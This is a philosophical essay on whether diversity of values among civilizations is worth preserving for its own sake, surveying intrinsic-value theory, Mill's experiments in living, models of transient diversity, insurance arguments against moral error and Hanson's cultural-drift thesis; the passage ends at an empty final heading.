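# Is Diversity of Values Among Civilizations Worth Preserving for Its Own Sake?

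## What does it mean to value diversity of values for its own sake?

Ethicists and researchers who study the long-term future disagree about whether a world of many societies with different values is better because of the variety itself, or whether variety matters only for what it protects and helps people discover. A *value system* is the ranked set of aims, ideals and norms by which a society or an agent judges what is worth doing. A *civilization* is a large society, on Earth or beyond it, that reproduces itself and has its own institutions and value system.

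Suppose there are two possible futures. In the varied future, a hundred civilizations live by different ideals. One prizes contemplation, another honor in contest, another family life, another the making of art. In the copied future, all hundred civilizations are copies of one, with the same institutions and priorities. Both futures contain the same number of people, and they are equally happy, safe and knowledgeable. Is the varied future better?

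Variety can raise happiness, guard against disaster and speed up discovery, so anyone comparing a varied world with a uniform one would normally count those benefits in favor of the varied world. Holding happiness, safety and knowledge equal in both worlds is an attempt to remove those benefits from the comparison and see whether any preference for variety remains.

### Means, ends and Napoleon's hat

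Something has *instrumental value* when it is good only because of what it brings about or prevents, as a mixed set of tools is good for a complicated repair. It has *final value* when it is good as an end, or for its own sake. It has *intrinsic value*, in the strict sense, when it is good because of what it is, apart from its relations to anything else. Philosophers traditionally treated final and intrinsic value as the same thing. Langton (2007), summarizing Christine Korsgaard, explains that they may differ because the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic concerns where a thing gets its value, while the distinction between ends and means concerns how people value it.

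Something can be valued for its own sake without being intrinsically valuable. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) give the example of a hat that belonged to Napoleon. People prize the hat because of its connection with Napoleon, which is a relation to something outside the hat, so its value is not strictly intrinsic. They reject the objection that such an object is only a means of feeling close to a famous person. Discussing a dress of Princess Diana's, they say that a wish for closeness may explain how the admiration arose, but that those who idolize Diana do not simply find the dress useful. They also reject the proposal that the value belongs to the fact that the object exists, which includes the link with its famous owner and so might be intrinsically good. They think this gets the order backwards, since the fact matters only if the object does.

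Diversity among civilizations could also have final value without strict intrinsic value. Someone might coherently value a varied future for its own sake because of its history, say because the variety grew out of the free decisions of many peoples. Many philosophers use "intrinsic value" loosely for both kinds of value, and the loose sense is enough for most of this dispute. Morrow, in *Towards a Consensus on the Intrinsic Value of Biodiversity*, calls it the "weak" sense, meaning value that is not instrumental. She distinguishes it from a Kantian sense, which applies to persons or sentient creatures and supports their moral standing. Claiming that diversity has intrinsic value in the weak sense does not imply that it has interests or rights.

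The claim also does not depend on any particular theory of where value comes from. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen draw an analogy to chess, where a move is legal because of the position on the board, even though human conventions make the rules. Similarly, diversity could be good because of features of the diverse group, even if human preferences are what make anything good.

### A property of groups

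In *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Baum and Owe (2024) argue that diversity is a property of "group objects": a frog and a human, taken together, can be diverse in the way that a single object can be tall or heavy. It makes no sense to ask how diverse one frog is, unless the question is about the microorganisms in its gut. This view leaves room for diversity to have intrinsic value in the strict sense, which depends only on a thing's internal properties. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen count a thing's relations to its own parts among these properties, so having four seats is internal to a car. Differences among the members of a group are internal to the group in the same way.

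A harder consequence to accept is that diversity belongs to the group and not to any of its members. The civilization that fills the copied future could also be one of the hundred in the varied future, and its citizens might live exactly the same lives in either. Any extra value in the varied future must therefore lie in the pattern. In *Valuing Diversity*, Livermore (2024) defends the value of diverse experience and accepts this conclusion, comparing diversity to equality, which is also a feature of how well-being is spread and not of any one person's well-being. The value of the pattern is also distinct from the value of the things in it. Morrow argues that if the value of life's variety were only the value of each particular species, the loss of variety would pose no problem of its own.

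The standard method for finding intrinsic value comes from *The Ideal*, the final chapter of G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). We test whether a thing is good in itself by imagining that it exists in complete isolation and asking whether its existence would still be good. We then judge how good it is by comparing it with other things imagined in the same way.

We cannot apply this test to diversity alone, because diversity requires things that differ. We can only compare two isolated wholes that are alike except in how varied they are. The opening choice has this form if we add that nothing else exists. Baum and Owe make such comparisons using imaginary cases, such as a capsule that outlives the universe. Moore's view allows a pattern to matter, because he held that wholes can be organic unities, whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts.

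The method has two weaknesses. It strips away every outside relation, so Napoleon's hat fails the test despite having final value. And an intuition about an isolated world may still come from experience of the ordinary one. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a paper on how to rank possible populations, Will MacAskill considers two ways to explain away the preference for varied worlds. People may be mistakenly crediting variety itself with the good it usually does. Or they may be hedging by favoring variety, which is sensible for someone unsure of what has value. MacAskill thinks the two explanations together don't fully account for the preference. But hedging is a problem for the opening choice, because fixing how much the inhabitants know doesn't settle the chooser's own doubts about which ideals are right. To answer without hedging, the chooser has to imagine being certain that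 the copied civilization's ideals are as good as any of the others, and it is unclear how well anyone can do that.

### How much diversity, and where

A hundred value systems could be diverse to very different degrees. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, identifies three properties, each necessary for diversity and none sufficient:

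- **Variety** is the number of categories.
- **Balance** is how evenly the elements fall across those categories.
- **Disparity** is how different the categories are from one another.

On Stirling's account, an ecological community of twenty kinds of beetle is less diverse than one with fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. An energy system that gets 90 percent of its supply from one of three very different sources may be less diverse than one that draws equally on three more similar sources.

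The same holds for value systems. If there are a hundred value systems but one has 99 percent of the population, variety is high and balance is low. A hundred sects of equal size that disagree only about the date of a festival have variety and balance but hardly any disparity. Whether those sects count as a hundred value systems or one depends on how much disparity is required between separate systems. Stirling doubts that any single formula for combining the three properties could be uniquely robust.

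Diversity can exist within a civilization, among its members and groups, or between civilizations. Livermore's "Copied Colonies" case separates the two. An advanced society sends out vessels to other stars, each of which will support about a million people. It can found every colony from the same million embryos, split into sets of identical twins, or give each colony its own founders. The identical plan is easier, so it produces more colonies and more total well-being. Livermore stipulates that this gain outweighs the insurance value of varied populations and that the colonists do not mind having so many doubles, but he still finds some reason to prefer the unique colonies. Each identical colony would hold a million different people and might be lively and quarrelsome, so the identical plan lacks only diversity between colonies.

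Diversity within civilizations and diversity between them can move in opposite directions. Morrow observes that a species can vanish from one community without going extinct, which lowers local diversity but not global diversity. Suppose that each of the hundred civilizations in the varied future admits followers of the other ninety-nine ideals, in equal numbers. Each civilization becomes more diverse, the differences between them disappear, and every value system still exists. If what matters is that each value system has followers somewhere, a single cosmopolitan civilization would be as good as a hundred separate ones. Anyone who thinks the mixing would be a loss must care about something more, perhaps whole societies organized around an ideal.

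### Four kinds of variety

Writers on this subject often switch between kinds of diversity without noticing. Four kinds matter here, and each can exist without at least one of the others.

| Variety of | What differs | How it can come apart from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Lives | What people do and experience | One shared creed that tells everyone to follow their own talents produces many kinds of life |
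| Values held | What people believe is worth doing | A hundred faiths may disagree about the purpose of life and still prescribe the same daily round |
| Genuine values realized | The real goods that a society achieves, such as friendship, knowledge and beauty | One civilization may achieve them all, and a hundred misguided ones very few |
| Independent powers | Who has the final say | One government can shelter a hundred ways of life, and a hundred sovereign states can share one creed |

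Much of the recent literature is about diversity of lives. MacAskill describes a varied world of people with different bodies, personalities, interests and accomplishments, but these people could all agree about ethics. Livermore writes about diversity of experience. Moore remarks that the best world we can construct would contain the greatest number of good things, provided that they do not spoil one another, but this concerns the goods a world realizes and leaves open what its inhabitants believe. An argument for any of these kinds of diversity is at best indirect support for diversity in the values people hold, which is what distinguishes the hundred civilizations in the opening choice.

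Whether there are several independent powers is a separate issue, though it is easily confused with the others in discussions of the far future. In a *unified future*, or singleton, one authority settles the most important questions for everyone. In a *plural future*, also called multipolar, several independent civilizations hold power and compete or bargain, with no authority above them. The opening choice could involve either kind of future, since the hundred different civilizations might live under a common authority that keeps the peace among them, and the hundred copies might be rivals.

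### Why monism and pluralism leave the question open

An older debate in moral philosophy, between value monism and value pluralism, is related to this question but does not answer it. *Value monism* is the view that there is one fundamental value, and that every other value is either a means to it or a form of it. A utilitarian who thinks that friendship and knowledge matter only because they add to well-being is a monist. *Value pluralism* is the view that there are several fundamental values, which can conflict and do not reduce to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes this view from political pluralism, which concerns how far governments may restrict people in acting on their values. Value pluralism also does not entail relativism, so a pluralist can hold that some value systems are wrong.

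Pluralism is a claim about values, not about how many cultures exist. A pluralist who believes in friendship, knowledge, beauty and justice may find all four a hundred times over in the copied civilization and think nothing is missing. Preferring the varied future on pluralist grounds requires a further premise, such as that no single society can realize every genuine value.

Monism doesn't settle the question either. A monist can value variety as a means, but Livermore argues that a monist can go further and hold that, even if only well-being matters, a world is better when its well-being is spread over many kinds of experience, much as an egalitarian thinks a world is better when well-being is spread more evenly over people. This may no longer be monism, since diversity now adds value that the amount of well-being doesn't capture. The *Encyclopedia* notes more generally that the more complex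 a monist's account of the good becomes, the closer it comes to pluralism. Either way, the variety Livermore values is variety of experience, which people who all share one value system could have.

### The rival answers

*Diversity of values is intrinsically good.* In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that diversity in general is valuable for its own sake, and he sees no good reason to exempt moral diversity, within limits that exclude Nazis. He acknowledges stating this view vividly without arguing for it, in the hope that readers already accept it. Baum and Owe also find intrinsic value in many types of diversity but would give it little weight against other goods.

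*Diversity of values is only instrumentally good.* Schwitzgebel contrasts his position with the reasons that Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen give in a draft paper: a society whose members care intensely about different things can pursue more goals, a few people with unusual moral visions may turn out to be right, and individuals do better when their priorities suit their temperaments. Someone who values diversity only for these benefits will be indifferent between the two futures if the benefits are equal. *The Reified Referent*, an essay replying to MacAskill, accepts that there may be good instrumental arguments but rejects the idea that a change could make a world better without benefiting any individual. If the essay is right, a pattern such as diversity has no value apart from its benefits to individuals.

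*Diversity of values is not good at all.* Baum and Owe raise this possibility when they observe that people confident in their own moral views will see moral diversity as a sign that others hold inferior views and pursue worse ends. Someone who thinks that one of the hundred civilizations has the right ideals will regard the other ninety-nine as mistaken, and will think the copied future is better if it copies the right one.

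*Diversity of values is good only as the product of free choice.* The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, another reply to MacAskill, comes close to this answer in arguing that value arises as people work out in their own lives what is worth caring about. On this view, the opening choice leaves out how the hundred civilizations came by their ideals, which is the most important fact. If a planner had assigned each civilization a different ideal, the resulting variety would have no value, and if all hundred had freely arrived at the same ideals, nothing would be lost.

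## Do different societies serve as experiments in how to live?

One reason to want many kinds of society is that nobody yet knows how best to live, and people who live differently produce evidence about it. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill called different ways of life "experiments of living". If this argument is right, variety is valuable as a means to knowledge. Mill applied the argument mainly to individuals, and extending it to whole civilizations requires further argument.

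### Mill's argument

Mill extends his argument for free speech to conduct. People are fallible, and most of what they take for truth is only half true, so agreement is worth having only if it results from a free comparison of opposing views. Likewise, customs deserve some deference as evidence of what earlier people learned from experience, but that experience may have been narrow, or they may have misread it.

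People can test many opinions by arguing about them, but Mill says the worth of a way of life has to be "proved practically" by someone who tries it. A society can't learn what communal child-rearing does to children through reflection alone. Mill doesn't expect most experiments to turn out well. Only a few people find a practice that others would do well to copy, and he thinks a society gets such people only if it leaves room for unusual ones. Everyone else benefits because people usually first notice a fault in their own way of living, or a chance to combine the advantages of both ways of life, when they meet someone who lives differently.

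People also differ in character. Mill doubts that it is easier to fit a person with a life than with a coat, which must be made to measure or chosen from a large stock. A routine that keeps one person's faculties in good order can crush another's. If everyone were alike, the experiments might identify one best life for all, but if people differ, the experiments may instead identify which lives suit which people, and variety would stay useful afterwards. However, a single society with a single creed could supply this variety in how people live.

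Mill also claims that individuality is itself part of well-being, apart from anything it helps people discover. He asks what someone's worth as a human being would be if others guided them along a good path and they never exercised their own judgment. He imagines automatons in human form that build houses, fight battles and even say prayers, and holds that exchanging people for them would be a considerable loss. This claim could hold even if we knew everything about how to live. But on this view the value lies in choosing for oneself, and variety is only the usual result. Mill seems to go further at one point, when he urges his readers to see that differences are good "even though not for the better". He is warning there against a pressure to conform that grows as people become more alike, so he may still be defending difference for what it protects.

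### Did Europe's divisions make it inventive?

Mill attributes Europe's continued improvement to its "plurality of paths". Its classes and nations lived very differently, and each found something valuable. They were intolerant, and each would gladly have forced the others to live its way. But such attempts rarely had lasting success, and in time each accepted the good things the others had found. Mill's warning example is China, which he says had excellent early customs, impressed them on every mind and then stood still for thousands of years. This is bad history, because China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) produced movable type, government paper money and early gunpowder weapons.

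More recent scholars have put the claim about Europe in a form that can be checked against evidence. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that modern economic growth began in Europe because nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire. He examines the occasions when someone might have done so, from Justinian's reconquests in the sixth century to Napoleon's wars, and concludes that success would have required events to go very differently. Without a single ruler, states had to compete, and people with unwelcome ideas could cross a border. Columbus, for example, won backing from Castile after failing to get it in Portugal.

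One could object that Europe's divisions were a by-product of whatever made it inventive. In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Mark Koyama, Youhong Lin and Tuan-Hwee Sng trace them to geography instead. They divide a map of Eurasia into small cells, give each cell its real terrain and farm productivity, and simulate centuries of conquest and secession. In the simulations, Europe tends to stay divided while China tends to unify. Either the terrain or the location of good farmland is enough to produce this pattern, and a fertile core in northern China plays a central part. The model doesn't include inventions, so it can't show whether fragmentation made Europe more inventive.

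The evidence linking political division to innovation comes mostly from comparing a handful of regions. Rival states also divided India and Southeast Asia for long periods, but no industrial revolution began there. Song China was inventive under one government, although supporters of the competition argument can point to its powerful northern neighbors. Division also brought Europe centuries of war. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that Europe gained from its divisions because its scholars belonged to a single intellectual community, so an idea that one state suppressed could still reach readers in another.

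Scheidel's argument, even if right, is about independent powers. European states disagreed bitterly over religion, but they shared much of their moral outlook, and better ships and steam engines served goals that nearly all of them had. The European record is therefore weak evidence that societies with different *values* learn more than societies with the same ones.

### Learning from others makes people alike

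The borrowing that improved Mill's Europeans also made them more alike. Mill saw this happening in his own day and blamed education, commerce and better communications, among other things. Yet in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), published two years after *On Liberty*, he welcomed the blending of nationalities. He thought it better for a Breton or a Basque to join the French nation than to "sulk on his own rocks", and he said the same of the Welsh and the Scottish Highlanders.

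Mill had some defense against the charge of inconsistency. He thought a blended people inherits the strengths of all its ancestors, and that blending does not extinguish the original types, because enough examples of them "are sure to remain". He also believed that free institutions are nearly impossible among people who lack fellow-feeling, especially if they speak different languages, so a state of many nationalities might endanger the liberty that individual experimenters need. He did not favor every absorption, and called Macedonia's absorption of Greece one of the greatest misfortunes in history. But he judged absorptions by which people was more advanced, and this is hard to reconcile with *On Liberty*, which warns that people are too fallible to be sure which ways of life deserve to survive. His claim that enough examples would remain was also only a forecast, and UNESCO now classes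 Breton as severely endangered.

In *Race and History* (1952), a booklet written for UNESCO, the French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss argues that no culture advances far alone. Cultures accumulate inventions by combining their discoveries with those of others, through trade, migration or war. He compares them to gamblers waiting for a long run of particular numbers at roulette. A lone player may wait forever, but players at several tables who pool their results can assemble the run much sooner. Lévi-Strauss sees a paradox in this, because cultures gain most from pooling when they differ, but pooling for long enough makes them alike and leaves them little to offer one another.

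Lévi-Strauss describes two ways in which societies have put off this outcome. They have created new internal differences, such as the class divisions that accompanied the rise of agriculture and industry, or they have brought in new partners, often by force, as colonial empires did. Both remedies are ugly, and he thinks both wear off. He concludes that humanity must save diversity itself, not the particular forms that each period has given it. In a 1971 lecture, *Race and Culture*, he added that creative cultures need a certain deafness to one another's values.

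Exchange between societies can continue indefinitely if new differences arise as fast as old ones disappear. Distance helps because civilizations around different stars would wait years or centuries for each other's messages, which might keep them different for much longer than neighboring countries on Earth.

### How much contact is best?

The philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled this trade-off mathematically, although his model describes scientists, not societies. The scientists choose between two methods, one that succeeds 50 percent of the time and one that succeeds 50.1 percent, without knowing which is better. In every round, each scientist runs 1,000 trials of the method that currently looks more promising, then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. Nobody gains evidence about a method that nobody uses, so a run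 of bad luck can lead all the scientists to abandon the better method permanently.

The scientists agree faster when they all see every result, but they are more often right when each sees the results of only two neighbors, because somebody then keeps using the unpopular method long enough to show that it works. Zollman's historical example is the stomach ulcer. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, most researchers dropped the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. The theory was right, but it took about thirty years to regain acceptance.

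The benefit comes from *transient* diversity, which lasts long enough to keep a group from settling on an answer too soon and then gives way to agreement. Zollman could also produce this diversity by making his simulated scientists stubborn. When he made them both stubborn and poorly connected, many groups still had not agreed after 10,000 rounds.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reran the model with other settings and found that limited contact helps only when the problem is hard, meaning there are few researchers, little data in each round and a small gap between the methods. With six researchers, the advantage shrank to about two percentage points when the better method worked 51 percent of the time, and to almost nothing at 53 percent. The paper concludes that isolation is poor general advice, although the value of transient diversity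 holds up across models. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino and colleagues) lists other ways to produce it, including people's reluctance to change course and errors in communication.

Questions about how to live may well be hard in this sense, because there are few societies, a trial can take generations, and luck easily outweighs the effects of a custom. If so, there is a stronger case for keeping societies somewhat apart than for keeping laboratories apart.

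A second model seems to support diversity more directly. Hong and Page (2004) argue in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a randomly chosen team can beat a team of the best individuals, because the best individuals tend to resemble one another. In their theorem, each possible solution has a value, and the task is to find the solution with the highest value. A problem solver is a rule that starts from one solution and returns one at least as good. Hong and Page assume that every solver sometimes stops before reaching the best solution, that whenever one solver is stuck another can make progress, and that a single solver is the best on average. It follows that, if the pool of solvers is large enough, some random group will outperform an equally large group of top performers.

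The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objects that the theorem needs a correction and is trivial once corrected. Suppose there are six solvers, each available in unlimited copies. Fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six, and the assumptions guarantee that all six together find the best solution. The best fifty out of 10,000 draws will almost certainly be fifty copies of the single best solver, and the assumptions make fifty copies no better than one. So the theorem compares the whole population of solvers with its best member.

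Thompson also repeated Hong and Page's computer simulation, in which ten rules picked at random from 6,840 beat the ten best. When she built groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median random group, so she attributes the result to randomness. The philosopher Daniel Singer disagrees in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), where he argues that the problem is how diversity was measured. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski replicate the models and conclude that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

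Both models assume a shared goal, which is a more basic limitation when they are applied to civilizations. Zollman's scientists agree on what counts as a cure, and Hong and Page's solvers all look for the same highest point, though they differ in their methods or beliefs. Societies with different values also disagree about what counts as success, so a civilization devoted to honor in contest and one devoted to contemplation could study the same results and each conclude that it had done better.

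### Who could read the results?

In a 1991 article on Mill, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed a test for conceptions of the good. A conception passes if the person living by it finds it compelling and can use it to understand and recover from a crisis. Her main example is Mill's own life. His father brought him up on the doctrines of the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, and Mill recalls in his *Autobiography* that as a young man he identified his happiness entirely with being a reformer of the world. At twenty he fell into a depression. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, explains that Anderson counts this as evidence against Bentham's outlook, which offered no remedy.

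This gives individuals a way to judge their own values inadequate without relying on someone else's standard. It is harder to apply to a society, because a society shapes the people who would have to judge it. In the early nineteenth century, the Welsh mill owner Robert Owen presented his factory village, New Lanark, as an experiment. Schliesser observes that the villagers learned Owen's principles from a very early age and that Owen published no data. The mill made large profits, but these didn't measure whether the villagers were living well. The villagers' approval would be weak evidence too, because people raised to approve of a system tend to do so.

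To address this problem, Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, suggests judging how a society's norms change rather than the outcome, since judging the outcome would beg the question. If a norm changed because people learned something or overcame a bias, that is a reason to think the change was progress. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after slavery as experiments in free labor, and argues that people are more likely to correct moral biases when everyone affected helps to design and interpret the experiment. Many British observers judged emancipation in Jamaica by its sugar exports, which fell, but freed people who had left the plantations to farm for themselves could see the same fall as a sign of success.

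Even fair-minded observers would struggle to count societies as separate experiments, because societies copy one another. Ten societies with the same custom may amount to only one experiment. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1889. Isolation would make the experiments more independent, but it would also keep others from learning the results.

### Separate civilizations or free individuals?

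Mill gives a reason to doubt that experiments in how to live require whole civilizations. Under liberty, he writes, there are "as many possible independent centres of improvement as there are individuals". Individual trials are quick and numerous, and the person who takes the risk usually suffers most of the harm if the trial fails. Mill defended experiments only at people's "own risk and peril". A civilization's experiments can't fully meet that condition, because most of the participants were born into them.

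But nobody can test a system of property or an established religion alone. Muldoon (2015), in *Expanding the Justificatory Framework of Mill's Experiments in Living*, extends Mill's idea to political life, where he thinks justification comes from people's ability to reject a consensus and try alternatives. Schliesser quotes him as including larger experiments in which diverse populations work out new rules for living with one another. Such experiments need groups, and some may need whole societies, because a commune inside a large state still depends on that state's courts, markets and army.

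Societies don't obviously need to be independent powers to serve as experiments in how to live. A federation could let its provinces live under very different laws, protect people's right to leave and publish the results. But the central authority could shut down any experiment whose results it disliked, so the learning argument supports sovereignty only as a safeguard against that. It also gives no reason to want a very large number of civilizations, since we will usually learn less from the hundredth trial than from the second.

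### When the search is over

Mill limited the argument when he first stated it, saying that diversity is good "until mankind are much more capable than at present" of seeing all sides of the truth. Its value as a source of discovery is therefore temporary, and keeping it longer can do harm. Wu and O'Connor warn in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* that the mechanisms that keep scientists diverse can also delay agreement on successful theories. Keeping some doctors on the old ulcer treatment for the sake of variety would only leave their patients ill.

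That date may be far off. New technologies and circumstances can reopen questions that seemed settled, and if genuine values conflict, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, there may be no single best way of life to find. Muldoon's view has no obvious end date, because it treats the ability to try alternatives as part of what justifies a political order. Rival ways of life might also insure against moral error, or against the gradual cultural decline that the economist Robin Hanson fears, but that benefit is separate from discovery.

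Suppose, however, that people had learned all they could from a hundred civilizations. They could write the lessons down, though some knowledge of a way of life probably survives only in those who practice it. To preserve that knowledge, they might keep a few communities going, much as a seed bank has to replant old varieties from time to time. But anyone who wanted all hundred civilizations to flourish at full size would need a reason other than discovery.

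## Does diversity insure against moral error and decline?

Even if civilizations learned nothing from one another, people would have a reason to keep several going, because any one might turn out badly. It might adopt the wrong values and prosper, for instance by filling a galaxy with contented people who ignore the suffering of the animals they eat. Or it might collapse, even with good values, because its people stop having children or can't keep their institutions working. Diversity could insure against both, but wrong values are harder to notice than a collapse, and a civilization may never discover that it has them.

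### Ten civilizations or one authority

Suppose that one authority controls all the resources of the future and has a 10 percent chance of holding values that are roughly right. Or suppose that ten civilizations each control a tenth of the resources, and each has an independent 10 percent chance. Someone might choose a figure this low if they accept the view, discussed by Moorhouse and MacAskill in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best achievable. People with very different worldviews agree today that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* rejects this agreement as evidence that their values will converge.

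If each civilization has an independent one-in-ten chance of getting its values right, the expected share of resources held by civilizations with sound values is a tenth, whether one civilization controls everything or ten divide control. But the chance that all ten get it wrong is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one gets it right is about 65 percent. Dividing control therefore makes it more likely that some resources are held by a civilization with sound values, but less likely that all of them are.

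Whether that is a good trade depends on how value grows with the share of resources governed by sound values. If doubling the share doubles the value, the arrangements are equally good. If each addition to the share adds less value than the last, dividing control is better. Suppose value is the square root of the share, so that a tenth of the resources yields about 32 percent of the greatest possible value. *No Easy Eutopia* defines amounts of value by the gambles worth taking, so a guaranteed tenth would be as good as a 32 percent chance of the best future and a 68 percent chance of extinction. The expected value is then 0.10 for the single authority and about 0.25 for the ten civilizations. If value instead requires all the resources to be governed by sound values, perhaps because one bad civilization would ruin the future for the rest, the single authority is far better.

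| | One authority | Ten independent civilizations | Ten that share one fate half the time | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone has sound values | 10% | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| Expected share in sound hands | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Expected value, square root of share | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Expected value, if the whole is needed | 0.10 | One in ten billion | 0.05 | 0.10 |

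Dividing control is a hedge for someone who doesn't know which moral view is correct. It also makes middling outcomes common. In the independent case, there is a 39 percent chance that exactly one civilization has sound values. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the possibility of divided resources to argue against the idea that nearly all futures are either close to the best or close to worthless.

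The example gives the single authority the same odds of sound values as each civilization, which may understate the authority's chances. An authority that gathered the best thinking from everywhere might do better than a lone civilization, and under the square-root assumption it would be the better choice if its chance of sound values exceeded about 25 percent. Dividing control also has a drawback that the table leaves out. If every ruler has a 10 percent chance of being monstrous, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of ten independent civilizations has a monstrous ruler. Division limits how much any one such ruler controls, but it does little for the people who live under that ruler.

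### When everyone makes the same mistake

The benefit in the example depends entirely on the civilizations forming their values independently. Ten copies of one civilization would all be right or all be wrong, so they would do no better than the single authority. If five civilizations take their values from one source and five from another, the chance that at least one is right falls from 65 percent to 19 percent.

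Ecologists have a similar idea about species, called the insurance hypothesis. As *Ecological strategies shape the insurance potential of biodiversity* explains it, species that seem redundant can increase when conditions favor them and make up for dominant species that are doing poorly. Researchers in China tested how diversity affects forests by planting plots with one to 24 tree species. *Species richness stabilizes productivity via asynchrony and drought-tolerance diversity* reports that growth was steadier in the more varied plots, mainly because different species did well and badly at different times. A forest of many species that all suffered in the same droughts would have had much less protection.

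Civilizations with different values could easily share the same moral errors. If they all descend from people on Earth, they may inherit the same blind spots. Religions that disagree about God, for example, can agree that animals don't matter. Competition can also cause shared errors. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over society, warns that institutions will come under pressure to replace people with machines, and that those that resist will lose out to those that don't. Rival states under that pressure might all make the same mistake without copying one another.

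Civilizations can do better by deliberately choosing different values than by choosing independently. Suppose that exactly one of ten candidate value systems is sound and nobody knows which. If each civilization adopts a different system, one of them is certain to be right, and the expected value on the square-root assumption rises from 0.25 to 0.32. This supports having different values, not just many separate powers. The argument fails if the sound value system isn't among the ten.

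### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks humanity used to be well protected against the failure of a way of life but has lost most of that protection. In *Our Big Oops* (2025), he argues that humans' great advantage over other animals is cultural evolution, in which people copy one another's behavior and natural selection favors groups with useful habits.

Individuals and firms can change some habits on their own, such as which tools they use, but conformity keeps other habits the same across a whole society. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson mentions organ donation, on which Iran has rules that no other country allows. Someone elsewhere who thinks Iran is right can't try its system. Norms like this improve only when whole cultures differ and the better-adapted ones outgrow the rest. Hanson compares them to the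 traits that all members of a species must share to breed. He believes that selection among groups matters more than selection within them. He points to biology, where more of today's life descends from species in small, fragmented habitats such as reefs and rivers, and to business, where industries made up of many small firms innovate more.

Selection keeps cultures healthy only if there is enough variety among them, bad ones fail quickly, cultures do not change too much at random, and the world they are adapting to does not change too fast.

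Hanson thinks all of these conditions held in 1700. Most people lived in one of hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with about a thousand members. War, famine and disease soon destroyed a village that adopted harmful customs, and its neighbors took over the land. People tried to live as their parents had, and the world's population took about a thousand years to double. Since then, states have merged the villages into one or two hundred national cultures, and the elites of those nations have formed a single global culture. Cultures now rarely die, because of peace and wealth. The world economy doubles in under twenty years, so cultures have more to adapt to, while activists and youth movements deliberately change customs for reasons that have little to do with survival.

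Under these conditions, Hanson expects norms to drift away from what keeps a society going, or back toward the habits of our foraging ancestors. He regards falling birth rates as the clearest sign. If trends continue, he thinks, population and then the economy will shrink, innovation will stop, and small religious groups with large families, such as the Amish and Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) Jews, will come to dominate the world. The Amish number about 400,000 and double every twenty years. At that rate there would be about 410 million of them after two centuries and 13 billion after three.

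A later restatement, *Our Eight Great Contests*, attributes the trouble to competition among large capitalist organizations, which changes technology and commerce much faster than norms can adapt. Hanson adds that AI able to replace people in most jobs would probably have the same problem. As a remedy, he suggests that a large group adopt a measurable goal that it holds sacred and that a collapse would prevent, such as the date by which a million people live in space. The group would then pursue the goal through futarchy, his scheme for choosing policies using prediction markets.

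### Could people create new cultures on purpose?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more hopeful. In *Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025), he describes Zuzalu, a 2023 experiment in which about 200 people lived together in Montenegro for two months. It inspired many similar gatherings, but Buterin noticed that they tended to become shorter and more generic, until they were little more than conferences. Interest in new forms of government and legal independence also faded, since people who disliked how a month-long gathering was run could just start another. He now wants these communities to have permanent sites.

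Buterin thinks governments can't design a culture from above, and that individual choice alone leads to a world where everyone drinks Coca-Cola, because some ways of living work only when a whole community takes part. He also rejects preservation as the only goal. He writes that cultures exist to serve their members, not onlookers who enjoy knowing they exist. He proposes new "tribes", groups with a shared history and shared values that would compete by showing the long-term benefits of their way of life, without violence or relying on whatever spreads fastest online. He defends variety as a means to better cultures and wider choice.

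Hanson's reply, *Cultural Variety Is Crazy Hard To Fix*, argues that such communities vary shallow features, such as food and clothes, rather than deep ones, such as attitudes to family, fertility, war and death. Deep features are the hardest for a small group to change while it lives among outsiders. They also work as packages. A norm of large families might look unattractive alone but succeed alongside a particular religion, division of labor and way of caring for the old. Nobody can easily tell which part of a package made it work, so a group has to try the whole package for generations. Only an insular group can do that, because otherwise its children will join the majority. Hanson concludes that the world needs many new cults, and that Buterin's efforts would fall far short even if they inspired a hundred times as much activity from others. He would prefer Buterin to experiment with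 forms of government, because he hopes a more competent one could then repair cultural evolution.

If Hanson is right about insularity, this insurance has serious drawbacks. He admits that breaking the world into closed groups would slow innovation and be hard to enforce. It would also confine children to communities they did not choose and might find hard to leave.

### Is survival the right test?

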